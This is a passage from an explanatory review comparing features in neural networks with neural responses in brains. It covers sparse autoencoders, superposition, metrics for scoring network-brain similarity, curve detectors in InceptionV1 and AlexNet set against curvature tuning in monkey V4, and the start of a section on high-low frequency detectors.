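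Researchers could also use the stimulation test proposed earlier for two known features to test a recovered one. They would stimulate neurons in the proportions given by one column of the dictionary, exciting those with positive entries and suppressing those with negative ones. If the column represents faces, the animal should report faces more often. As a control, the researchers could randomly shuffle the amounts of stimulation among the same neurons. If the column's positive and negative entries roughly balance, a shuffled pattern across 449 neurons would typically overlap with the original by only about 0.05. Both patterns would add the same total activity, so a difference in behaviour would show that the particular combination of neurons matters.

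Researchers should also compare the effect of stimulating the dictionary's pattern with that of stimulating the best single neurons and clusters found by simpler methods. If stimulating ten face neurons works just as well, the pattern is a convenient summary of cells that were already selective. If the pattern works and its individual neurons respond to a confusing mixture of things, the case for a hidden feature is much stronger.

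A failure would be harder to interpret. A dictionary element describes the activity that accompanies a feature, but later areas may detect the feature from a different combination of the same neurons. In the sparse autoencoder described earlier, for example, the weights that detect an element can differ from the weights that reconstruct it. Researchers could therefore stimulate along both directions. They would also have to consider that they may be able to reach only a small fraction of the neurons in the pattern.

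## Whether separating superposed features brings networks and brains closer

A network and a brain could represent the same features and still look different if each mixes them differently. Some researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder to separate a network's features, then check whether these resemble brain activity more closely than the network's units do. This requires far less brain data than fitting a dictionary to brain recordings.

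### Two ways to score similarity

Both methods start with the responses of a network and a brain to the same images or sentences. Linear regression predicts the response of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of the network's unit activities:

ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

Researchers fit the weights on some of the images, then correlate the predicted and real responses to the rest. Most use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They often divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

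Unit matching is stricter. It pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other and averages the correlations for the best possible pairing. Soft matching extends this to systems of different sizes by letting a unit divide its share of the match among several partners. If one system has two units and the other has three, each unit has a share of one half in the first system and one third in the second.

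Suppose system A has two units with activities f₁ and f₂, and system B has the same features rotated, so its units have activities 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂ and 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best one-to-one pairing of units has an average correlation of only 0.71. Regression from A predicts B perfectly, because each of B's units is a weighted sum of A's. This tolerance of linear mixing is useful if the theorem that Klindt and colleagues rely on applies, because the theorem guarantees that networks recover features only up to a linear mixture.

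These two systems have no superposition, so a low matching score isn't evidence of it. When each system represents three features with two units, regression scores fall too. Let A's units be f₁ − f₂ and f₃, and B's be f₁ and f₃ − f₂. Regression from A can't predict B's f₁ exactly, because A has f₁ only in combination with f₂. But if features 1 and 2 rarely occur together, a ReLU can separate them, since ReLU(f₁ − f₂) gives f₁ and ReLU(f₂ − f₁) gives f₂. The table shows approximate scores before and after this separation.

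| Comparison | Unit or soft matching | Regression from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, rotated | 0.71 | 1 |
| Three features in two units | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The same, with only A separated | 0.45 | 1 |
| The same, with both separated | 1 | 1 |

Regression requires only A to be separated, because its weights can mix the features again to match B, while soft matching requires both A and B to be separated. The soft-matching score falls in the third row because no unit in B has activity that rises with feature 2.

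Liu and colleagues show that if two systems encode the same n features in m units each, through unrelated random mixtures, regression explains only about m/n of the variance, or about 10% for 1,000 features and 100 units. Two systems that share only some of their features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair compresses its features more. These results assume that the mixtures are unrelated, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that visual neurons have strikingly similar tuning across individuals and species, which suggests that some features reliably have dedicated neurons.

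### Separating features in artificial networks

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested the idea on artificial networks and then on brain scans. They first calculated how much mixing lowers a matching score. If each unit in one system represents a single feature and each unit in the other mixes n features equally, the best correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.2 for 25. Recovering every feature exactly from both systems would restore the correlation to 1.

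They trained pairs of toy networks to compress 64 features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Almost every unit's mixture of features had a correlation below 0.5 with the closest mixture in the other network, so the two networks had arranged the same features differently.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 elements on each network and compared the elements instead of the units. Soft-matching scores rose considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units. They approached 1 for those with 32, which had room for nearly all the features, but fell for those with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-unit networks had stored different features, a difference that no method of separation could remove.

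The test on full-sized image networks is less direct, because nobody knows their true features. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of vision transformers, again with different starting weights, on 50,000 photographs. Separation raised the matching scores in a deep layer of both designs. In an intermediate layer, it raised them for the transformers but lowered them for ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent rarer, more complex features, which are better suited to superposition. In simpler layers, the autoencoder's errors may outweigh the benefit of separation.

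The regression results fit the theory less well. An autoencoder's elements usually predicted the other network's units better than the original units did. But when the researchers replaced the units of both networks with elements, the score fell below the score for the original units in every case except the largest toy network. The score should have risen if the autoencoders had recovered the true shared features. Longon and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate across two imperfect autoencoders.

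Liu and colleagues also found higher scores after separation for most pairs of layers in two kinds of image network, DINO and CLIP. However, they trained the autoencoders jointly, so the elements found in one network also had to reconstruct the activity of the other, and it isn't surprising that they predict it well. There were also twice as many elements as units.

### Predicting brain scans from separated features

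For the brain comparison, Longon and colleagues used fMRI recordings from the four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. They predicted the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in higher visual areas. In one person, replacing the networks' units with autoencoder elements improved prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. The autoencoders were trained only on the networks' activity.

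An autoencoder also gives the regression many more predictors. Testing on new images guards against overfitting, but a larger set of predictors can still improve predictions on those images even if it doesn't separate any features. In the example above, the regression improved because it gained access to ReLU(f₁ − f₂) and ReLU(f₂ − f₁). It could closely approximate both using a large enough collection of random weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU.

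Longon and colleagues therefore included autoencoders with the same design but random weights as a control. This is the right comparison, but the gains of 13.9% and 3.5% are relative to the network's original units, not to the random autoencoders, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the improvement came from separating features or from having more nonlinear predictors. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that the autoencoder might be constructing new representations instead of undoing superposition.

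Another way to address the problem is to limit how many predictors the regression can use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) does this with ordinary network units, predicting each neuron from a small number of them. In V1, a network with random weights predicted neurons nearly as well as a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units. When it could use only a few, the trained networks generally had a clearer advantage. Applying the same limit to autoencoder elements would give a fairer estimate of how closely individual features match the brain.

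### Assigning one feature to each voxel

Mao and colleagues matched each voxel to a single autoencoder element instead of using regression. They used data from all eight people in the same dataset and six image networks, including CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-segmentation network SAM. For every layer, they trained an autoencoder with 16 times as many elements as the layer has dimensions. They standardized the responses of each element and voxel across images, then calculated the cosine similarity between them, which is then the same as their correlation. They assigned each voxel the element with the highest similarity.

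The highest similarity, 0.76, was for one voxel in one person, after a search through every layer of all six networks. Averaged over voxels and people, the best match was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variance. CLIP's vision transformer had the highest average of any single network, 0.23, and SAM had the lowest, 0.20.

These averages are too high to be explained by random noise. With about 9,000 images, chance correlations have a standard deviation of roughly 0.01, so even the largest of 150,000 such correlations would typically be about 0.05. But searching the network's original units might produce equally good matches, so the averages don't show that separating features helped.

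The method also leaves out the ReLU, the step that separates the features. Mao and colleagues compared voxels with each element's activity before the ReLU, when it is still a weighted sum of the network's activities plus a constant. In the earlier example, f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₁ differ only in sign until the ReLU makes them into two features. The results are therefore about directions in the network's activity, not the sparse codes themselves.

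Some of the matches agree with what neuroscientists already know. In the last layer of CLIP's transformer, the elements that best matched areas selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food responded most to images of those things. Mao and colleagues also trained regression models to predict voxel responses, and compared the similarities among the assigned elements with those among the regression weights. The average agreement ranged from 0.19 for CLIP's transformer, which did best on the other measure, to 0.50 for a network called MAE.

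Mao and colleagues' most ambitious maps project each layer's activity onto the surface of the cortex. They conclude that CLIP's transformer uses simple visual information to build up meaning in its early layers and then reconstructs simpler information later. That conclusion assumes that an element does roughly the same job as the brain area it matches, and an average correlation of 0.23 is weak evidence for that.

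This study and Longon and colleagues' study mostly used a single summary of the image or its central position, which loses information about where things are. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) describes a sparse method that keeps the position of each visual pattern. This should be particularly useful for early visual areas, where receptive fields are small.

### Sparse features of language models

In language, separating features has made predictions easier to interpret but not more accurate. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. The activity of GPT-2 XL, a language model, predicted their brain responses with an average correlation of 0.310, compared with 0.304 for the elements of a sparse autoencoder trained on that activity.

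The elements did let Guo and colleagues test which kinds of information mattered. They sorted the elements into types with help from another language model and human annotators. The elements concerned with meaning scored 0.285 by themselves, compared with 0.198 for the same number of randomly chosen elements. This comparison controls for the number of predictors, but it doesn't test the elements against the original units. All the elements not concerned with meaning scored 0.189 together, so the two groups carry much of the same information.

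Guo and colleagues also divided the meaning elements into five categories, such as emotion and space, and used earlier brain studies to predict which of five regions each would fit best. They marked ten of the 25 combinations of category and region as likely. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten (p = 0.007). The network's features therefore recovered a known map of the brain. This is a good check on the method, though the map itself came from earlier brain recordings rather than from the network.

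*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) reports a similar result with stricter selection. Eight people each heard 200 sentences three times. The language model had 2,304 dimensions and the best autoencoder had about 32,000 features, but the researchers selected an average of only 18 features for each voxel. These predicted the brain responses about as well as the language model's original activity did, and better than features mismatched to the sentences.

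For voxels that responded strongly to difficult sentences, surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are to the language model, predicted responses about as well alone as with the model's features added; the difference was not significant. Researchers who left out surprisal might have credited the features with this result.

The features also helped Lepori and colleagues interpret voxels that earlier analyses had not explained. They found 32 voxels whose responses depended on features related to people, such as relationships and pronouns, then searched 1,490 others for the same combination. In the five people with more than three close matches, 143 of the 178 matching voxels were in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds. Of the voxels that the features predicted well but in a different combination, 20 of 86 were in that region. The search didn't use the voxels'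 locations, so the concentration of matches in this region is some evidence for the interpretation, although three of the eight people did not clearly show the pattern.

Lepori and colleagues' autoencoder learned its elements in nested groups, starting with those that describe the model's activity most broadly. The first 128, about 0.4% of the total, were the most useful for predicting brain activity. They take this as a sign of a deeper correspondence between the model and the brain, but acknowledge that voxels are a coarse measurement, which may favour general features. If neighbouring neurons respond to different fine details, a voxel's average may show only what their responses have in common.

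In *Disentangling Superpositions* (2025), Alicia Zeng and Jack Gallant likewise report that sparse features predict brain responses to stories as accurately as dense ones do. They explain that when features overlap in the network, different combinations of them can give the same prediction, so one cannot tell from the regression weights what a voxel responds to. Separating the features makes the weights easier to interpret, even if accuracy stays the same.

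The lack of improvement in language counts somewhat against the theory, which predicts that separating features should help wherever superposition limits regression. The models' original activity may already predict most of what fMRI can measure, errors in the autoencoders may cancel out the benefit, or superposition may not be what limits these predictions.

### What a gain reveals about the brain

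A higher score after separation is evidence about how the network stores its features, but not much evidence about how the brain does. We could use system A from the earlier example, which has three features in two units, to predict two imaginary brains. One stores the three features in superposition, like system B, and the other has a separate neuron for each.

| | Regression from A's units | Regression from A's separated features |
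|---|---|---|
| Brain with superposition | 0.79 | 1 |
| Brain with one neuron per feature | 0.80 | 1 |

The gain is almost the same in both cases because it comes from separating the features in A. Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. If the gain in their fMRI results proves larger than random autoencoders produce, it will be a measured match between a network's features and a brain's, whether or not the brain encodes them in superposition.

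Unit matching with recordings of single neurons could be more informative. If individual neurons closely matched individual separated features, that would be evidence that the brain has dedicated neurons for those features rather than representing them in superposition. A poor match would be ambiguous, because the brain could be using superposition, a rotated code or different features. Voxels can't be used for this test because each one combines the activity of many neurons.

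## Curve detectors and curvature tuning in area V4

Curves are a good test case for comparing single neurons with single units, because researchers have measured responses to them closely in both monkeys and networks. V4 is the middle stage of the visual cortex, between V1 and IT. Physiologists had described V4 neurons that prefer curves by the 1990s, long before anyone found similar units in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges this. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 therefore did not predict anything new about brains, but measurements could still show that they respond to curves in the same way as V4 neurons.

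### Boundary fragments in V4

In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested neurons in two monkeys with 366 simple filled shapes. They built the shapes by joining convex pieces of boundary, which bulge or point outward, to concave pieces, which curve inward. The shapes included teardrops, crescents, triangles and four-pointed stars, most in several orientations. Each shape appeared inside the neuron's receptive field for half a second, usually five times, while the monkey looked at a small spot.

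The researchers isolated 409 neurons, selected 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars in preliminary tests, and completed the main test on 109. Their results therefore describe V4 neurons that respond to complex shapes, not V4 as a whole.

None of the 109 neurons responded to only one type of shape. Most responded to a variety of shapes that had a similar boundary in one place. One neuron, for example, fired for crescents, triangles, teardrops and stars if they had a sharp point at the bottom left. To describe this, Pasupathy and Connor gave each piece of boundary two numbers. Its curvature, c, runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. Its angular position, a, is its direction from the centre of the shape, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response is

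R = k · max[ exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²) ]

Here μc and μa are the neuron's preferred curvature and position, σc and σa are its tolerances for each, and k sets the overall strength. The maximum is taken over all pieces of the boundary, so only the best-matching piece affects the response. The best fit for one neuron had μc = 1 (sharp points) and μa = 180° (on the left), with tolerances σc = 0.39 and σa = 23°.

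| Best-matching piece of boundary | Predicted response, as a share of k |
|---|---|
| Sharp point at the left | 1 |
| Medium convex curve (c = 0.75) at the left | 0.81 |
| Sharp point at the upper left | 0.15 |
| Sharp point at the right | 0 |

The median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.46. It rose to 0.57 when the model also included the curvature of the two neighbouring pieces. A model based on edge orientation reached only 0.21. Much of the remaining variation was noise, since each shape appeared only a few times. Pasupathy and Connor estimated that the more detailed curvature model explained about 55% of the variance that any model could have explained.

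Most curves in the shapes pointed away from the centre, so a curve at the top nearly always pointed up. A neuron that seemed to prefer curves at the top might instead prefer curves that point up, wherever they are on the object. Pasupathy and Connor therefore tested 29 neurons that preferred sharp points, using teardrops whose tips pointed in different directions and could be off-centre. The offset that produced the strongest response usually changed with the tip's direction, and in 23 neurons it changed in a way that kept the tip in roughly the same place relative to the body of the teardrop. This supports the idea that position on the object matters, at least for sharp points.

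### When the shape moves

If a neuron encodes a place on an object, its preferences should stay the same when the whole object moves within its receptive field. Pasupathy and Connor tested this in 33 neurons by moving a few selected shapes, including one that excited the neuron and one that did not. The shape that excited the neuron produced the strongest response across positions in every case. But two studies from 2013 suggest this test was too coarse.

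In *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4* (2013), Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues recorded from 93 neurons in two monkeys. They flashed chains of three bars, ranging from a straight line to a C, at 25 positions. Of the 80 neurons with clear shape preferences, those that preferred straight or slightly curved lines tended to keep the same preference across the receptive field. Neurons that preferred tight curves still preferred them at other positions, but generally in different orientations.

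A test with two shapes can miss changes in a neuron's curve tuning between positions. Suppose a neuron responds to curves A, B, C and D with 10, 6, 2 and 1 spikes at one position, and with 5, 2, 9 and 1 at another. The curve that produces the most spikes changes from A to C, but a test with only A and D would miss this because A produces more spikes than D at both positions.

Sharpee, Kouh and Reynolds (2013), in *Trade-off between curvature tuning and position invariance in visual area V4*, also found that neurons tuned to tighter curves tolerate less change in position. The review *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* calls this result surprising because neurons generally become both more tolerant of position and more selective for complex features from one visual area to the next.

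Nandy and colleagues suggest that V4 neurons tolerate shifts of only about a third of the receptive field, even for larger shapes. This makes it less likely that the neurons encode a position on an object regardless of where the object is. However, the stimuli were contour fragments rather than closed shapes, and each lasted only 16 milliseconds. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that slower signals from other neurons might add information about the object later in the response.

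### Curves or Fourier power

Some V4 neurons might tolerate changes in position because they don't encode position. In 2006, Stephen David and others proposed that V4 neurons respond to an image's spectral power, which measures the strength of stripes of each orientation and width, wherever they appear in the image. Such a neuron could respond differently to different shapes without detecting curves.

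Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, tested this on the recordings from the same 109 neurons. Turning an image upside down, by rotating it 180°, changes f(x, y) into f(−x, −y). If F is the Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into stripes, then

|F(−u, −v)|² = |F(u, v)|²

so the rotated image has exactly the same spectral power. The spectral model therefore predicts that a neuron will respond equally to a teardrop pointing left and one pointing right.

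For most of the neurons (68 of them), responses to a shape and its 180° rotation were about as similar as responses to any other two rotations of the shape. Simulated neurons that followed the spectral model, with realistic noise, responded much more similarly to the two. The curvature model explained significantly more of the variance overall, although the spectral model fit a subset of neurons that seemed to be tuned for orientation.

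These results count strongly against the spectral model as a general account of the 109 neurons. But they don't show that the neurons encode positions on objects, because a neuron that only detects curves pointing to the left would also distinguish the two teardrops.

### Ten curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 contains units that respond to such local curves. Olah and colleagues describe a family of them in an early layer, mixed3b, each tuned to a different orientation. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Nick Cammarata and others on the team then spent months studying ten of these units, and the team offered seven kinds of evidence that they detect curves.

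| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthesize images that excite a unit | The images contain curves, even when the optimization also rewards variety. |
| Find photographs that excite it | The strongest responses are to curves in the expected orientation, and moderate ones to flatter or misaligned curves. |
| Draw artificial curves | Some responses are 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners have much weaker effects. |
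| Rotate the photographs | As one unit stops responding, the unit for the next orientation starts. |
| Examine the incoming weights | The weights form an understandable procedure for detecting curves. |
| Examine the units that receive the output | They respond to shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. |
| Build a copy by hand | The copy responds to curves much as the original does. |

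The first four tests resemble those physiologists use. The rotation test, for example, gives each unit a tuning curve with a single smooth peak. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the responses.

Weak responses are harder to interpret. For one unit, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded. Images that produced strong responses nearly always contained a suitable curve, but strong responses are rare. Images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the unit's total activity. Some of the rest was probably due to labelling errors, since many images that seemed to have no curve turned out to contain a faint one. The unit could also have a rare second function.

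### How the weights detect a curve

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Units that respond to edges at one orientation feed units that respond to lines and rough curves. These feed the full curve detectors. At each point along its preferred curve, a detector receives positive weights from early units that match the curve's direction there. It receives negative weights from early units that prefer curves in the opposite orientation.

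A simplified detector for bowl-shaped curves takes input from three positions. On the left, a line that slopes down counts +1 and a line that slopes up counts −1. On the right, the signs are reversed. In the middle, a flat line counts +1. The detector adds a bias of −1 to the total and passes the result through a ReLU.

| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl-shaped curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
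| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Arch | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The negative weights keep the output for the arch at zero even if the flat middle part is very strong in an image and the bias is too small to cancel it. Rotating the pattern of weights gives a detector for another orientation. InceptionV1's own weights rotate this way from one curve detector to the next, so explaining one largely explains the others.

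In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to build a curve-detecting network, setting its roughly 50,000 weights by hand instead of training them. Its units responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations approximately as the original units did, although they responded less well to colour and texture. This is strong evidence that wiring of this kind is enough to produce the tuning, but it does not show that a brain uses the same wiring.

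### The missing orientations

The ten detectors leave gaps between some of their preferred orientations. InceptionV1's "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly explain these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to check whether combinations of units represent the missing orientations. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many elements as there were units in the part of the layer it covered.

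Some elements closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. One double curve unit contributed mainly to three elements, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve element was an artifact of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double curve element became weaker and the single curve elements stronger, as expected if the network represents two separate curves.

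Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, without a systematic test or the random-weight control described earlier. But the new elements fit a family of units that researchers had already studied in detail, and Gorton tested them with the same drawn curves, so they are more convincing than elements with only a plausible label.

Gorton's first autoencoders covered only one branch of the layer, a group of units with filters of the same size. Later ones covered the whole layer and showed that many features span several branches, though curve detectors are among the features most concentrated in a single branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this work and gives examples of superposition across layers.

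*Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* reports that curve-preferring neurons also cluster in patches of V4, and notes that a separate study, *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, found similar patches. V1 and V2 contain some of these neurons but no such patches. The resemblance to InceptionV1's branches is only an analogy, since the network's designers created the branches.

The missing detectors make it harder to compare units with neurons. Pasupathy and Connor found that the preferred positions of their V4 neurons were spread fairly evenly around the object. A neuron that prefers a curve that falls in a gap between InceptionV1's detectors would have no matching unit, even though the network represents that curve.

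### The V4 shapes in AlexNet

The most direct comparison used a different network, AlexNet, which is an image classifier trained on photographs. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed it 362 distinct shapes from the V4 experiments. AlexNet's first five layers (Conv1 to Conv5) are convolutional, so they repeat the same units across the image. In the last three (FC6 to FC8), each unit receives input from the entire image. Pospisil and colleagues counted repeated units only once, which left 22,096 units.

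The researchers fitted the curvature model to each unit as if it were a neuron. About 13% of units did not respond to any of the shapes and 7% responded to only one, so they excluded units whose responses were much sparser or less sparse than those of V4 neurons. They also left Conv1 out of the main conclusions because its units receive input from areas smaller than the shapes.

In every layer from Conv2 onwards, the median correlation with the model was somewhat higher than the 0.48 that Pospisil and colleagues calculated for V4, and the fits improved modestly in deeper layers. But units have no noise, and when the researchers corrected for noise in the recordings, V4's median was higher than any layer's. The choice of neurons also favoured V4, since Pasupathy and Connor had selected ones that responded to complex shapes.

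Two controls strengthen the result. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations were below 0.07, so the model does not fit just any set of responses. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none came close to the best units in the trained network or the best V4 neurons. Much of the similarity therefore comes from learning to classify photographs rather than from the network's design.

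A unit can fit the curvature model well without being tuned to curvature. The responses of one unit in Conv2 had a correlation of almost 0.8 with the model's predictions, apparently because the unit preferred shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength, but its preferences among them were almost unrelated to the original ones. In photographs, it responded to lines at a particular orientation, including lines inside textures. It had fitted the model because shapes with a point at the upper left also have long edges at that orientation.

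The researchers therefore measured how well each unit's preferences survived a change of position:

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) · SD(pⱼ)

TI stands for translation invariance. Each p is the list of responses to all the shapes at one position, and both sums run over every pair of positions. The score is 1 if the preferences are the same everywhere and 0 if they are unrelated. It gives less weight to positions where the unit barely responds. For example, suppose the responses at two positions each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, while those at a third have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated with the others. TI is then 90/120, or 0.75, although the average of the three correlations is 0.3.

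Unlike the curvature fits, TI increased greatly with depth. Pospisil and colleagues compared it with recordings of 39 other V4 neurons and looked at which parts of photographs excited the ten most V4-like units in each layer. They set no threshold for calling a unit V4-like, so their results compare whole layers with V4 and don't give the percentage of units that qualify.

| Layer | Median TI compared with V4 | What excites the most V4-like units in photographs |
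|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | Lower | Lines, combinations of orientations and textures |
| Conv3 and Conv4 | Lower | Often parts of outlines, such as the lower edge of a dog's paw, or whole circles |
| Conv5 | Similar or higher | Often parts of outlines in particular objects, such as pointed wolf ears and steeples |
| FC6 to FC8 | Similar or higher | Kinds of object, such as golf balls or red wolves |

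The untrained network had much lower TI than the trained one, and its FC units very rarely reached the trained FC units' median. Convolution repeats the same unit across the image, but a single unit becomes tolerant of position only if training also produces suitable weights.

The most V4-like unit was in FC7, with a correlation of 0.77 and a TI of 0.91. The best V4 scores were 0.80 and 0.97, but they came from different neurons in different experiments. The FC7 unit also responded to more than outlines. For the most V4-like units in FC6 and FC7, the best photograph produced four to five times the response of the best shape. The ratio was more than eight in FC8 and only about two in Conv2 to Conv4. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the deeper units combine outlines with texture, colour and other properties. They consider Conv3 to Conv5 the best models of V4, and of these layers only Conv5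 also matches V4's typical tolerance of position.

Finally, Pospisil and colleagues compared units with neurons directly, without using the curvature model. For each of the 109 neurons, they chose the best-matching unit using four-fifths of the shapes and tested the match on the rest. The unit predicted the neuron's responses better than the curvature model did for 53 neurons and worse for 56, but only 21 of these differences were significant. After they removed the part of each neuron's response that the curvature model explained, the units' median correlation with the remainder was only 0.29. The units and the model therefore mostly capture the same aspects of the neurons' responses. They did not report this direct comparison for the untrained network, so it is less well controlled than the results for curvature and position.

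### A local curve or part of an object

The V4 recordings and the AlexNet tests are strong evidence that both systems contain cells or units that respond selectively to curves. The AlexNet tests measured this match with good controls. It is less certain whether the two systems encode the same variable. A curve detector in InceptionV1 responds to a curve with a certain orientation at a certain place in the image. The V4 model instead describes a piece of boundary by whether it bulges out of the object or into it and where it lies around the object's centre.

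These descriptions lead to different predictions when the same curve belongs to different objects. For example, an arch can be the top of a ball or the underside of a bridge.

| | Top of a ball | Underside of a bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Curve in the image | Arch | Arch |
| Curvature relative to the object | Convex | Concave |
| Position relative to the object's centre | Top | Bottom |

A unit that detects arches should respond to both, while a neuron that encodes convex curves at the top of an object should respond only to the ball. None of the studies described here made this comparison in V4 and a network.

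Several findings, including the teardrop test, suggest that at least some V4 neurons take account of the object. Pospisil and colleagues cite evidence that curvature-tuned neurons respond less to accidental contours, which appear where one object hides part of another and do not belong to the hidden object's real shape. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* cites evidence that V4 neurons are tuned to curvature relative to the shape's size, and reports that its own artificial V4 cells learned the same tuning. Doubling a shape's size halves the actual curvature of every part of its boundary but leaves this relative curvature unchanged. The evidence from size is less decisive, however, because InceptionV1's curve detectors accept a wide range of radii and might also keep responding when a shape grows.

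By contrast, Nandy and colleagues measured limited tolerance of position, which suggests that many V4 neurons' responses depend on where a curve falls in the receptive field. V4 may contain both kinds of neuron, or neurons that fit neither description exactly.

The evidence that networks encode positions on objects is weaker. Some units in AlexNet's middle layers seem to respond to outlines in photographs, but researchers judged this by looking at examples. Pospisil and colleagues list tests with accidental contours and partly hidden shapes among those still needed. They also did not check whether their V4-like units include the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in AlexNet. The data therefore support the claim that some neurons and units have similar tuning for curves, but do not yet show that this tuning represents the same thing in both.

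### Preferred images and wiring

Researchers can also compare V4 with artificial networks using most exciting images, which are synthesized to activate a neuron as strongly as possible and don't depend on a set of shapes chosen in advance. In 2023, Konstantin Willeke and others synthesized such images for more than 1,200 V4 neurons in monkeys and tested the method by showing images to the animals. The synthesized images contained textures and even eyes as well as shapes, so curves are only part of what V4 represents. The neurons formed groups with similar preferences, some of which resembled features in artificial networks.

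InceptionV1's curve detectors respond slightly more to a curve when short lines stick out from it at right angles. A team that synthesized images for a neuron in macaque V4 found that one of the most effective was a circular shape with lines protruding from it. The resemblance is intriguing, but evidence from a single neuron supports no more than an analogy.

Similar responses also don't show whether V4 uses the same circuit. Among these studies, Nandy and colleagues came closest to testing this in another part of their experiment. They mapped each neuron's responses to single short bars on a fine grid, then tried to predict its responses to the curved chains from a weighted average of its responses to the bars. One neuron that preferred medium curves responded best to horizontal bars in one place and to bars tilted in opposite directions on either side, the same arrangement as in the bowl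 detector above. The prediction had a correlation of 0.67 with the neuron's responses at that position.

Across all the neurons, the predictions typically explained about 25% of the variance. Information about bar orientation significantly improved the predictions for neurons that preferred medium curves, but not for those that preferred tight ones. Some neurons may seem to prefer tight curves only because such curves fit the irregular edges of their receptive fields. Combining orientation signals can therefore explain part of V4's curvature tuning, but evidently not all of it.

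The experiment traced no connections, and the weighted average has no counterpart to the negative weights from opposing curves. Researchers could test the circuit by silencing some of a V4 neuron's inputs. In the simplified bowl detector, removing the input from the left reduces the response to a bowl from 2 to 1. If V4 is wired similarly, silencing the inputs that prefer the curve's slope on one side should weaken the neuron's response to its preferred curve by a predictable amount. Silencing inputs that prefer the opposite slope should not change that response.

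## High-low frequency detectors and two-part receptive fields in mouse visual cortex

Physiologists knew about V4 neurons that prefer curves before anyone found curve detectors in a network, but high-low frequency detectors were found in a network first. In January 2021, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, by Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Chris Olah and two others, described fifteen units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and coarse texture on the other. In February 2026, a team studying mouse V1 published evidence that many neurons there have a similar preference. Olah and his colleagues had said in 2020 that correctly predicting a feature in animals would be extremely strong evidence for universality, so it matters how closely the two findings agree and whether the first predicted the second.

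High-low frequency detectors and the two-part receptive fields in mouse visual cortex both involve spatial frequency, which measures how often light and dark alternate over a given distance. Fur has a high spatial frequency, and an out-of-focus background has a low one.

### Units that respond to a change in texture

The fifteen units are in mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the curve detectors. Schubert and colleagues had not expected them, because their use in a vision system is less obvious than that of curve detectors.

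Images synthesized to excite one of these units show a fine pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. When the optimization also rewards variety, other details change but the contrast in frequency remains. The photographs that excite the units most strongly often show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird. Such changes in frequency often mark the edge of an object, but the units also respond to them within an object, for example where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen.

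To measure tuning curves, Schubert and colleagues drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the patterns and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of directions, and together the units covered all directions. The directions span 360 degrees rather than 180 because swapping the high- and low-frequency sides gives a different stimulus.

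### How the network builds and uses them

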